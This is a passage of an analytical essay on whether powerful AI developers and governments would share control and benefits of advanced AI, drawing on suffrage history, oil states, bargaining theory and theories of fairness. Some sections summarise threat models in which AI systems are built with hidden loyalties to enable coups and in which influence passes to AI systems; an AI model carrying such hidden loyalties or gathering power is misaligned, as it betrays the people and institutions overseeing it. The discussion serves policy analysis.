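Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, offer an explanation that doesn't require a threat. Suppose 100 rich men can vote, and 40 of them are undecided between two parties. A party with 100 to spend can give each undecided man favours worth 2.5, or it can build a sewer worth 1.5 to every resident. It will buy the 40 votes, and the other 60 men will get nothing. If those 60 extend the vote to 1,000 people, of whom 400 are undecided, the same money buys favours worth only 0.25 each. The sewer now wins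 more votes, so the majority of the elite gain by sharing power.

British cities badly needed sewers. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and epidemics that began in London's poor districts spread to the rich ones. Between 1790 and 1890, local government's share of public spending rose from 17 to 41 per cent, and much of the increase went on water, drains and roads. Spending on poor relief fell after 1832, which is hard to explain if the purpose of reform was to buy off the poor. But transfers did increase after the 1890s, by which time many more working-class men could vote. Lizzeri and Persico regard their account as a complement to the explanation based on the threat of revolution, and that seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence.

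Both explanations rely on conditions that AI could remove. Fear of revolt depends on people being able to revolt successfully. The demand for sewers depends on the rich catching the same diseases as everyone else and being unable to buy their own protection. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* describes a related group of theories in which elites share power when they can't pay for a valuable public project by themselves. An elite with enough income from AI could pay for such a project alone.

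### Governments and companies that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work. Being needed for that work gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

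Farmers, drivers and baristas supply people with coffee because those people can pay for it, and they can pay mainly because somebody finds their own work useful. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers for over a century. If AI did the work instead, most of that money would go to the AI's owners, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

Governments depend on people in similar ways. They tax workers' incomes, so they have a reason to keep workers educated and healthy. They recruit soldiers and police from the population, so they risk mutiny if they mistreat the population too badly. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. An AI that could generate most tax revenue, watch the population and operate weapons would make governments less dependent on people in each of these ways.

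People could lose bargaining power without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may worry about falling behind a rival that automates its army. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend some of that money lobbying against rules that would slow them down. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people could simply use politics to protect their economic position, or use their economic position to protect their political influence.

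In the milder of two possible outcomes, people live comfortably on dividends or government payments but have little influence over where society is going. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities in a booming economy.

A commenter had similarly argued in reply to Habryka that liberal governments empowered ordinary people because their work and ideas were too valuable to waste, and that nothing guarantees this will continue. The commenter's other example, China, complicates this argument. Many American politicians expected trade and growth to make China democratic, but its economy grew and its government used digital technology to tighten control. The economy needed hundreds of millions of skilled workers, and they still didn't get a free vote. Being needed gives people some leverage, but rulers can often meet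 their demands with higher living standards alone.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the incentive to cooperate will cover fewer people as AI improves. Most people would move towards the position of C, whom A and B could safely ignore. Kulveit and colleagues also think much of the lost influence could pass to AI systems instead of a human elite. In that case, a purely self-interested developer might have more reason to bargain with the AI systems than with the people they replaced.

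The forecast depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume technology progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled while some essential jobs still needed people, those workers could become more powerful, because everything else would depend on them.

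### What happened in oil states

Some governments, usually those of oil-producing countries, already get most of their money without relying on their citizens' work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Some writers expect an "intelligence curse" to resemble the "resource curse" in these countries. Like oil, advanced AI takes enormous capital to develop, and a few companies and governments are likely to control it. Once AI provides most of a government's income, spending on schools no longer pays for itself.

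Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) compared countries with their own past, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no systematic tendency for oil to hold back democracy. Andersen and Ross replied that such a long period hides a change in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries gained control of oil profits, much of which had gone to foreign companies. They argued that the curse appears from about 1980. If they are right, how much AI weakens citizens will depend on both how much income it generates and who collects it.

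Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares two countries that were desperately poor in the 1970s, have had the same kind of one-man rule for decades, and later earned about the same per person from natural resources.

| | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| **Oman** | 159 | 9 |
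| **Equatorial Guinea** | 263 | 109 |

The political scientists Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers provided schools and hospitals because they feared being overthrown. In the 1960s and 1970s, the rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to remove them, and they used these services to win over its potential supporters. Comparing countries around the world, Eibl and Hertog found that oil states that had faced such a movement had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil states that hadn't. Separatist movements had no such effect, perhaps because better hospitals don't satisfy people who want their own country. Threats also didn't lead to more welfare in countries without oil, whose governments found it harder to pay for both soldiers and schools.

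Oil wealth made it cheaper for rulers to be generous, but in Eibl and Hertog's account they mostly shared it when they had something to fear. This gives some reason to doubt a common reply to worries about AI, that a society rich enough to look after everyone at little cost will probably do so. A government made rich by AI that had nothing to fear could resemble Equatorial Guinea's, unless its leaders cared about their people or had to answer to them.

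Norway is the hopeful example. It saved its oil money in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But it had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and little corruption before it found oil. Several of the countries where companies are building the most powerful AI are also long-established democracies, so Norway may be a better guide to their future than Equatorial Guinea. However, even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials, who can refuse to carry out orders.

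### Coups that need few people

A small group that wants to seize a country by force normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to go along with it, and it can't be sure in advance that they will. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that a government later relies on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

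Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of influence that nobody intends, whereas a coup is deliberate and could be quick. A coup with an automated army would also weaken an assumption that protects voters in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Taking back the vote was risky for the elites who extended it in the nineteenth century, and an automated army would reduce that risk.

The possibility of a coup also changes the bargaining between powerful parties. A government that fears a company has built hidden loyalties into its models has a reason to inspect them, and a company that fears a president with a private army has a reason to build models that refuse to help with a coup. Each would be protecting itself, but people without bargaining power would benefit too, provided that the rivals don't agree to share control.

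### What people might keep

People can keep their influence after their work loses its value if their rights don't depend on that work. Retired people in rich democracies, for example, do little paid work, but they vote, own property and can go to court, and governments try hard to please them. Eibl and Hertog note that welfare programmes tend to last because people organise to defend them.

However, retired people rely on institutions run by working-age people, many of whom expect to benefit from the same rules later. The case is harder when almost everybody depends on rules that a few owners of AI would prefer to change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws, interpret them and advise on which to pass. Citizens would find it increasingly difficult to tell what they were voting for or whether they had got it.

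Shares could replace wages as a source of income, but few people own enough of them. If all income came from ownership, the poorest half of the world's adults would get only about 2 per cent of it, in line with their share of wealth, unless governments redistributed some of the rest. Wider ownership would have to come while most people still had some leverage to demand it.

Finally, people might still be able to cause trouble by striking while their work matters, suing, protesting and refusing to comply. The vote of 1831 is encouraging because peaceful petitions seem to have moved members of parliament more than riots did. But those members had to win elections and could not predict what the crowds would do. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI surveillance would let governments detect and stop unrest before it put pressure on them.

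AI might also do some of the bargaining. In the race example, whichever of A and B had the better negotiating system might capture more of the gain from their deal. If the best systems are expensive or their developers keep them for their own use, this will favour parties that are already strong. Giving everyone an excellent negotiator would help bad hagglers who have something to trade, but it would do little for C, who has nothing to offer.

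### Who is at the table in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign.

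The one-page accord sets out four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't hack into other systems. It should have an internal team to check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor to check it again, and a committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might later become law.

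Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or require a particular method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

If the companies keep their word, people who weren't party to the commitments will be somewhat safer from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. That benefit is worth having and resembles what C got when A and B agreed to build more carefully. But none of the four layers gives the public a say in what the systems are for or a share of what they earn. The companies promise to check that their models are aligned, but they don't have to decide whose preferences the models should be aligned with.

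The American and Chinese governments have been holding their own talks. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he called for AI that stays under human control and "serves the well-being of the people", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Trump had said beforehand that he didn't intend to negotiate limits, but the two sides agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI. The United States also proposed a system for notifying each other, presumably of dangerous incidents.

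The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. China's state news agency reported that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

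Xi's phrase about people's well-being comes closest to a promise to people outside the talks, but it lets each government decide what well-being requires. A dictator with an obedient robot army would satisfy "human control", since the phrase doesn't specify which humans.

The military commitment could matter more to ordinary people than it appears to, because it would keep some people able to refuse an order. The protection depends on how many of them there are. If thousands of people must agree before an army fires on a crowd, its leaders have to consider what those people think, but if a single officer approves each operation, they can choose one who will say yes. As Bessent described it, the agreement covers military decisions, so both governments could still automate their police.

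## Self-interested reasons to share more widely

If a few companies and governments settle an AI's goal among themselves, everyone else has to rely on their goodwill. Several writers argue that even a selfish company or government would do well to share more widely than it has to. They change the earlier bargains' assumptions about how much the parties value a larger share, when they negotiate, what they have in common, or how their choices relate to those of agents they will never meet.

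### When a larger share adds little

In the original race example, A refused an equal split because half of the control was worth only half as much to A as all of it. But most things that people want for themselves add less value the more of them they already have, as a second house usually adds less than the first. Suppose instead that each party's utility is the square root of its percentage share, so that full control is worth 10 and half is worth about 7.07. A still has a 56 per cent chance of winning the race without a disaster, so it expects 5.6 from racing. Half of the shared AI, with its 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, is worth 0.9 × 7.07 = 6.36, so A accepts an equal split.

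With diminishing returns, A would accept any share above about 39 per cent, where it previously insisted on 62, so it would now agree to an equal split. But B would also settle for less, 2.4 per cent instead of 16. With both changes, Nash's rule gives A about 72 per cent of the control, only slightly less than the 73 per cent it gave before.

The case for sharing is stronger when there is much more to share. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources, and argued that cooperating would then be a safer way to get rich than fighting. "Paretotopian" combines "Pareto" and "utopia", and describes a future that leaves almost everyone better off and almost nobody worse off.

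A later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, assumes that each doubling of a party's resources is worth the same to it, which makes utility the logarithm of resources. Suppose two parties each hold half of everything. If the total grows by half, a party that takes 90 per cent of the new total gains about two and a half times as much utility as one that takes 50 per cent. If the total grows a thousandfold, a party that takes 90 per cent gains less than 9 per cent more utility than one that takes 50 per cent.

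This matters because a grab can fail. If a failed attempt to take 90 per cent leaves both parties with only what they have now, the attempt is worth making only when its chance of success is higher than this:

| How a party values resources | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 41% | 92% |
| Square root | 35% | 74% |
| In direct proportion | 29% | 56% |

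A failed grab that led to war would cost more than this and push every figure up.

On a logarithmic scale, having 90 per cent instead of 50 adds the same utility whatever the total. A larger total deters greed because the greedy party has far more to lose if the deal collapses. Drexler thinks real people would be even easier to deter than the logarithm implies. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care a great deal about getting $200,000 instead, but much less about whether a windfall brought $100 million a year or $200 million.

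For the same reason, it matters that the parties foresee the growth and decide about all of it at once. If the thousandfold increase came as a long series of 50 per cent increases, each negotiated separately, every round would look like the table's first column.

Drexler also acknowledges that some desires don't fade with abundance. Only one country can be the richest, however rich all of them become. Vast wealth helps a little, since everyone can live well even while large inequalities persist, but it doesn't satisfy people who want power over others. A government may also want a larger share because it fears what its rival will do with the rest. Drexler believes that unequal powers could still make themselves secure against each other, but leaves arguing for this to further work.

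A more basic objection is that, for some goals, more resources are always useful. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, imagine that most people want a comfortable, familiar kind of utopia while a smaller group wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. But two groups that value each additional galaxy as much as the last have much less to gain from trade, unless the same use of resources can satisfy both. Two people who want to fill the universe with the worship of different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

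Great wealth may also make such goals more common. As people satisfy their ordinary wants, they spend more on whichever want fades most slowly. A party that now behaves as the table's first row describes might therefore behave as the last row describes once it is rich enough.

The key premise is that the powerful will soon have almost all they want, so they would lose little by sharing. If each party gave a tenth of its thousandfold fortune to outsiders, its gain on the logarithmic scale would fall by only about 1.5 per cent, so a ruler with even slight concern for other people would probably share that much. But a ruler with no such concern would have no reason to give even that much to C, who can't disturb the deal.

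### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that rival powers can both gain by promising to share while neither knows who will dominate. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make the promise, just as an insurer has no reason to cover a house that lightning has already struck.

In the paper's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. If either gains a decisive advantage over the other, it will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. At even odds, each side has an expected utility of 2, the same as it would get from 100 units for certain. An agreement to take 5,000 units each would give each side fifty times as many units as that.

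More generally, if the United States has a probability p of winning, its expected utility without a deal is 4p, and it will accept any agreement that gives it at least 10<sup>4p</sup> units. Half of the total has a utility of about 3.7, so the United States prefers an even split to the gamble when p is below about 92 per cent. China prefers it when p is above about 8 per cent, so both sides prefer an even split between those limits.

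An even split that both would accept may still not be the one they choose. The last column below adds the result of Nash's rule to Forethought's example:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept | Leader's share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 80% | 16% | 0.06% | 78% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 88% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 98.5% |

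Under Nash's rule, each side gets a share close to its chance of winning. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), finm's summary of the paper, suggests that deals made in ignorance of the outcome tend to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power. That seems right for two powers with even odds. When the odds are uneven, the side more likely to win has more bargaining power, even if neither side knows who will win.

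The leader may also expect a better deal by waiting, but the weaker side can offer it enough now to make an early deal better for both. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 80 per cent, and next year's news will move that to either 70 or 90 per cent with equal probability. Suppose too that any deal normally gives each side the least it would accept plus half of what remains. The leader would then get about 5,789 units by agreeing now and an average of 6,148 by waiting. If the weaker side offers 6,148 now, the leader will prefer that certain amount to two uncertain results with the same average. The weaker side keeps 3,852, which is also its average from waiting, and it too prefers the certain amount. Forethought concludes that both sides can always do better by agreeing early, whatever the current odds, as long as they agree on what the odds are.

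Such a deal faces the commitment problem that Fearon described, because a side that becomes confident of winning has a reason to break its word. Forethought considers several remedies. The two powers could expand at the same pace and monitor each other closely enough that neither could secretly gain a decisive lead. Each could install AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the government that built them. They could also build a joint force to enforce the terms, run by AI that both had inspected. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination would work, but nobody has tested any of these remedies, and officials may find them too strange to trust.

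A shorter agreement would be easier to sign. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent would turn out to be. But if one side is much stronger by the time of the review, it can demand new terms, so both sides will race to be the stronger one by then.

Commenters on finm's summary preferred other agreements. OscarD wanted the United States and China to build one AI together instead of dividing the future into two camps. Each country would have some influence over the AI's values, and the AI could enforce the bargain itself. Michael Dickens replied that two governments able to cooperate this well should first agree not to build a superintelligence until people broadly agreed on how to do it safely. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested settling only the general principles of the exchange now and leaving wiser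 people or systems to interpret them later.

Cotton-Barratt's suggestion responds to the danger that people who make early deals may sign away things they don't yet understand. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal part of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit in advance, perhaps to a tenth of their eventual claim, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

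The argument relies on each side having something to lose if the other wins and something to give if it wins itself. A third country with no chance of winning would want protection against the others' victory, but it can't offer anything in return because it has no possible victory to share. It expects 1 unit without a deal, and the two powers can reach an agreement without its consent. The same is true of the farmer on another continent. Real negotiators know whether they are governments or farmers, unlike negotiators behind John Rawls's imagined veil of ignorance.

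### Aims that many people hold weakly

In the last two arguments, each party wants resources for itself. People also want some things for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, but will often give up very little of their own money to get them. The economist Milton Friedman pointed out in 1962 that they may still care. A person distressed by poverty benefits equally from its relief whoever pays, so many people might gladly contribute if everyone else did, but not otherwise. Economists call something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it a public good. When the benefit is the satisfaction of a moral wish, it is a moral public good.

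Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* illustrates how much people might gain by contributing to such goods together. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can use it for a private project that nobody else values, such as simulations of themselves, or for something everyone values, such as a civilisation of flourishing people. Each person values their own project a thousand times as much as an equal amount of the shared good.

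Suppose a million people each own one galaxy. A galaxy is worth 1,000 to its owner if used for a private project, and 1 to each person if used for the shared good. Acting alone, each owner chooses the private project and gets 1,000. If they all agree to fund the shared good instead, each gets 1,000,000. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, without having become less selfish.

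The gain depends on the number of people taking part. A thousand people would only break even, and a hundred would each get 100 from the agreement instead of the 1,000 they could have had alone. In general, for the agreement to benefit them, the number of people who hold power must exceed the ratio of how much they care about their private projects to how much they care about the shared good. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible.

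Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely, but it is hard to persuade people who already hold power to do so. Suppose that 100 people own all million galaxies, 10,000 each, and that their private projects are worth 10 million to each of them. If they gave the galaxies away to a million people who then funded the shared good, each original owner would get only 1 million. For owners with equal holdings and values like these, giving galaxies away would leave them better off only if there were already more than a thousand of them. The argument therefore gives A and B no reason to admit anyone else, though it does give a large ruling class a reason to act together for a common purpose.

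Even a large group has to deal with free riders, because each of the million owners would do best by keeping their own galaxy while the other 999,999 contributed to the shared good. One solution is an assurance contract, under which people contribute only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, no one can gain by refusing, but a single stubborn or confused person can block it. If it requires only 90 per cent, each person may hope that it will succeed without them.

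Forethought calculated how often a 90 per cent contract would succeed if everyone weighed these considerations and chose independently whether to sign:

| People | Value of the shared good, relative to a private one | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 33% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 99% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 0.001% |

In the last case, a successful contract would cost each signatory $1 and bring benefits worth $900. It still fails because one signature among 100 million is very unlikely to decide the result. Advanced technology could make the problem worse by letting people alter their own minds. Those who expected such a contract might make themselves stop caring about the shared good to avoid paying for it.

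Forethought concludes that taxation is the most promising method. Many people would hold power, and a government would make all of them pay for the goods they had collectively voted for. Some people would have to pay for goods they didn't want, as taxpayers do now. This method also assumes that the government can tax the owners of powerful AI, which a few very powerful owners could prevent.

The result also depends on how people's wants change with wealth and price. The galaxy example assumes that a second galaxy is worth as much to its owner as the first. On other assumptions, the advice to spread power can fail:

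- Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, and rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. If that continues, coordination makes the shared good cheaper without leading anyone to spend more on it, and it makes no difference how many people hold the money.
- People's private wants may run out. Suppose each person wants 1 unit for private use and no more, but wants that unit so strongly that even coordination can't tempt them to give it up. If a dictator owns 1,000 units, 999 go to the shared good. If 100 people own 10 units each, only 900 do.
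- If people can't coordinate and each extra private luxury matters less than the last, one very rich person will usually fund more of the shared good than many moderately rich ones, because the rich person runs out of tempting luxuries sooner.

The argument requires many power-holders who care at least slightly about the same thing and can make one another contribute to it. Under those conditions, agreements among them can greatly help beings with no bargaining power. A million people with a very weak concern for animals could together give animals far more than any of them would give alone. But the power-holders choose which cause to support, and it may be a narrow one. Forethought imagines someone who values their nation's benefit at a hundredth of their private projects and humanity's at a ten-thousandth. With a billion fellow nationalists and 10 billion people in total, this person gains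 ten times as much from a national agreement as from a global one. A group could also agree to fund something worse than its members' private projects, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly.

### Cooperating without contact

Forethought mentions that even a dictator might have enough partners in other parts of the universe, whom the dictator would never meet or hear from. The idea goes back to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1983 described a kind of cooperation he called superrationality. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* presents it with a simplified version of Hofstadter's game.

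Twenty people who can't communicate each receive a letter asking them to reply "C" or "D". Replying "C" gives $2 to each of the other 19 people, while replying "D" gives the sender $5. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each person gets more by replying "D" whatever the others do, but if everyone does so, each gets $5 instead of the $38 they would get if everyone replied "C".

Now suppose Hofstadter adds in the letter that he chose the players because they all think alike about puzzles of this kind. Whichever choice you reason your way to, the others have probably reached it too. Your choice is evidence about their choices, though it doesn't cause them. Let r be how much more likely each of the others is to choose "C" if you do. Choosing "C" then raises what you can expect from them by 19 × $2 × r. When r is above about 13 per cent, this is more than the $5 you give up.

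People on Earth rarely think enough alike for this to matter, and they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. Oesterheld applies the idea to a universe, or a collection of universes, so large that it contains vast numbers of other civilisations. Some of their members will face choices like ours and reason about them as we do. Many will care about what happens elsewhere, including here. If we give some weight to their values when we lose little by doing so, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours. Researchers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

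Oesterheld gives the example of someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with very little left. She could spend her resources on removing the last trace of it, or on creating a society full of art and science that agents elsewhere would value a hundred times as much. Elsewhere, an art lover may live in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering. If both reason the same way, both do better when each helps the other's cause.

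This way of cooperating removes the free-rider problem for anyone who accepts the reasoning, because deciding to free ride is evidence that similar agents have decided the same. The number of partners also doesn't depend on how many people hold power on Earth. A dictator who funds a widely shared good instead of a private project can take this as evidence that many others are doing the same.

### Why the strong might help the weak

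Superrational cooperation is unusual in that the agents you help needn't be able to help you. Oesterheld illustrates this with a long line of players, each of whom can keep $2 or give $5 to the next player. Nobody can repay the person who helped them. But if the players think alike and don't know their places in the line, a player who gives has reason to expect that the person before them gave too. Giving is the better choice if it raises the probability of that by more than 40 percentage points, since 40 per cent of $5 is $2.

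A powerful civilisation that discovers a primitive one is in a similar position. Its advisers might recommend destroying the weaker civilisation and taking its resources, since it can't fight back and has nothing to trade. But even stronger civilisations may exist. By sparing the weaker one, the powerful civilisation gains evidence that stronger ones, reasoning in the same way, will spare it. The strong should therefore treat the weak as they would want anyone stronger to treat them.

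None of the other three arguments gives a selfish ruler a reason to help someone who has nothing to offer and poses no threat. If this argument works, an AI's owners could have a reason to count C's preferences. But it faces several serious objections, most of which Oesterheld discusses.

The first concerns the theory of choice behind it. According to causal decision theory, a rational agent considers only what an action would cause. Your letter doesn't affect the other players' letters, so on this theory you should reply "D" however similar they are to you. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, usually through Newcomb's problem. In it, you can take a box alone or with a second, smaller prize, and a very reliable predictor has already put money in the box only if it foresaw that you would leave the smaller prize behind. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 30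 per cent of professional philosophers would take both prizes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20 per cent would take only the box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing, but a developer who accepts the theory has no reason to cooperate in this way.

Another difficulty is that the agents whose choices are most strongly correlated with yours are close copies of you, which probably want what you want already. Agents with different values may reason so differently that your choice is almost no evidence of theirs. Oesterheld replies that people with very different values can share a way of making decisions, and that a large number of agents can make up for weak correlations. If your cooperating makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate,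 you can expect 10 million more of them to do so. Forethought's authors disagree with one another about how closely values and ways of making decisions are linked, and so about how much an agent could gain.

The argument can also fail when agents know their position. A player who learns they are first in the line has nobody behind them, so they keep the $2, and cooperation unravels from there, as in repeated games with a known last round. An agent can avoid this by committing to give before it learns its position, or by always choosing the policy it would have chosen before learning it. A company that knows it is the strongest party on Earth might still be unsure of its rank in the universe, but whether that makes it generous depends on whether it takes distant civilisations seriously.

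The argument also covers fewer of the weak than it seems to. Oesterheld holds that superrational agents lose nothing by excluding those who don't cooperate superrationally, because every agent who does knows this rule won't exclude them. A primitive civilisation might qualify if its members reason about such choices, but a chicken or a baby would not, nor would most adults, who have never considered the question. Those excluded would benefit only if enough of the cooperating agents cared about them.

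Anyone who accepts the argument must still decide how much weight to give each of those it covers. Oesterheld favours having every cooperator pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, and considers making the weights equal. An agent that chose its policy before learning its own position might want equal weights. But they require a common scale for utility, and they can leave the powerful worse off than if they had refused to cooperate. In his example, a millionaire who gave equal weight to a beggar's preferences would devote half of her resources to them and get little in return. He suggests instead that everyone should gain equally from cooperating, perhaps after adjusting for the resources that the holders of each set of values contribute. That adjustment would bring back weighting by power, so the millionaire's values would gain far more than the beggar's, and values that nobody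 with resources held would gain nothing.

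## Adding fairness as a separate premise

A self-interested AI developer may have good reasons to share with its rivals, but those reasons rarely apply to someone like C, who can neither help nor hinder the developer. Including C as an equal requires a premise about fairness. Philosophers have proposed several such premises, which introduce equality at different points in the argument.

### Choosing rules without knowing who you are

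Harsanyi defended equal weights with a thought experiment, which Fleurbaey and colleagues explain. An impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. If the observer were certain to be a particular person, they would rank outcomes as that person does. An observer who also follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms will rank social arrangements by average utility. An AI that followed this ranking would give everyone the same weight.

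This argument gives everyone's preferences equal weight because it gives the observer an equal chance of being each person. Suppose the observer instead had a 60 per cent chance of being the government, a 39 per cent chance of being the company and a 1 per cent chance of being someone else. The same reasoning would then support an AI that weights their preferences in those proportions. The axioms don't determine the chances, and Harsanyi chose equal ones because he wanted the observer to be impartial.

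A would do slightly worse under this kind of impartiality than by racing B. Suppose, as before, that each party's utility is the square root of its percentage share of control. A then expects 5.6 from racing, B expects 1.4 and C expects nothing, an average of 2.3. If all three shared one AI equally, with its 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, each would expect 5.2. The observer would choose equal shares, and so would A if it had an equal chance of being any of the three. Real uncertainty about who will win can make sharing worthwhile, but A knows which party it is. It expects more from racing than from equal shares, and it would expect 7.6 from dividing the AI with B under Nash's rule and leaving C out.

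Rawls also asked what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, but he rejected Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances because it would lead people to gamble with society's most basic institutions. He argued that people behind the veil would first secure equal liberties for everyone, and then fair equality of opportunity. After that, they would maximize the worst-off group's share of "primary goods", such as rights, income and self-respect, which are useful whatever a person wants from life.

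Economists call this last rule maximin. It often leads to the same choice Harsanyi's observer would make, such as equal shares in the race example. The choices differ when helping the worst-off means large losses for other people. Suppose one policy gives three people 9, 9 and 4 units, and another gives them 6, 6 and 5. Harsanyi's observer would choose the first, because its average is higher, while someone following maximin would choose the second. Harsanyi thought that giving the worst-off absolute priority could require redistribution extreme enough to start a civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that when economists have used maximin to design taxes, the results haven't been extreme, because the rich respond to incentives.

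Rawls builds equality into the veil itself by removing people's knowledge of their strength and wealth, because he thinks these facts shouldn't influence the choice of principles. A might agree about what it would choose behind the veil and still ask why that should bind it now. The economist Ken Binmore, in a chapter for Fleurbaey and colleagues' book, raises a similar question about another of Harsanyi's arguments, which asks people to serve the common good instead of themselves. According to Binmore, Harsanyi can answer only that they have a moral obligation to do so, which just restates the claim that they ought to.

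T. M. Scanlon's test, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), does not need a veil of ignorance. Roughly, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The people judging the principles know who they are, but they are all looking for rules that others with the same aim could accept. Scanlon imagines a man trapped under equipment at a television station, in severe pain, while millions watch a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast. However many people are watching, he can reasonably reject a rule that leaves him there until the match ends, because no single viewer has an objection nearly as serious as his.

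The test treats people as equals because each person's objection needs an answer, and many small benefits to others can't be added up to override it. C could reject a rule that gave it nothing if A and B would lose little by giving it something. But the test needn't lead to equal shares. If A did most of the work, it might reasonably object to getting no more than C. Equal standing, meaning that everyone is owed a justification, therefore demands less than equal weight.

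Under Scanlon's test, A can't reject a rule just because A would do better by fighting, since others who want rules that everyone can accept have no reason to respect that objection. But if A isn't already looking for such rules, the test doesn't give A a selfish reason to start.

### Did fairness evolve to settle disputes?

Many people like the idea of imagining themselves behind a veil, even if doing so brings the powerful no advantage. Binmore explains why so many people find the idea attractive by arguing that they already use something like it. Suppose two hunters never know which of them will have food to spare next week. Both gain from agreeing that the lucky one will feed the other, and to make that agreement each has to consider both positions. Bargaining behind a veil goes further, because you have to imagine someone else's life and not only your own bad luck. Binmore traces this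 ability to families, where evolution favours helping relatives in proportion to the genes they share (an eighth for first cousins).

A shared sense of fairness helps people who deal with each other repeatedly settle on one of the many arrangements they could sustain, without fighting over the choice. To agree on what is fair, they have to compare one person's gains with another's. Binmore argues that they learn how to do this from their culture, by copying people who do well. In his model, these comparisons eventually reach a point where nobody could gain by pretending to make different ones. Each person then gets exactly what they would have got by bargaining face to face under Nash's rule, so in the long run "fair" shares simply reflect bargaining power.

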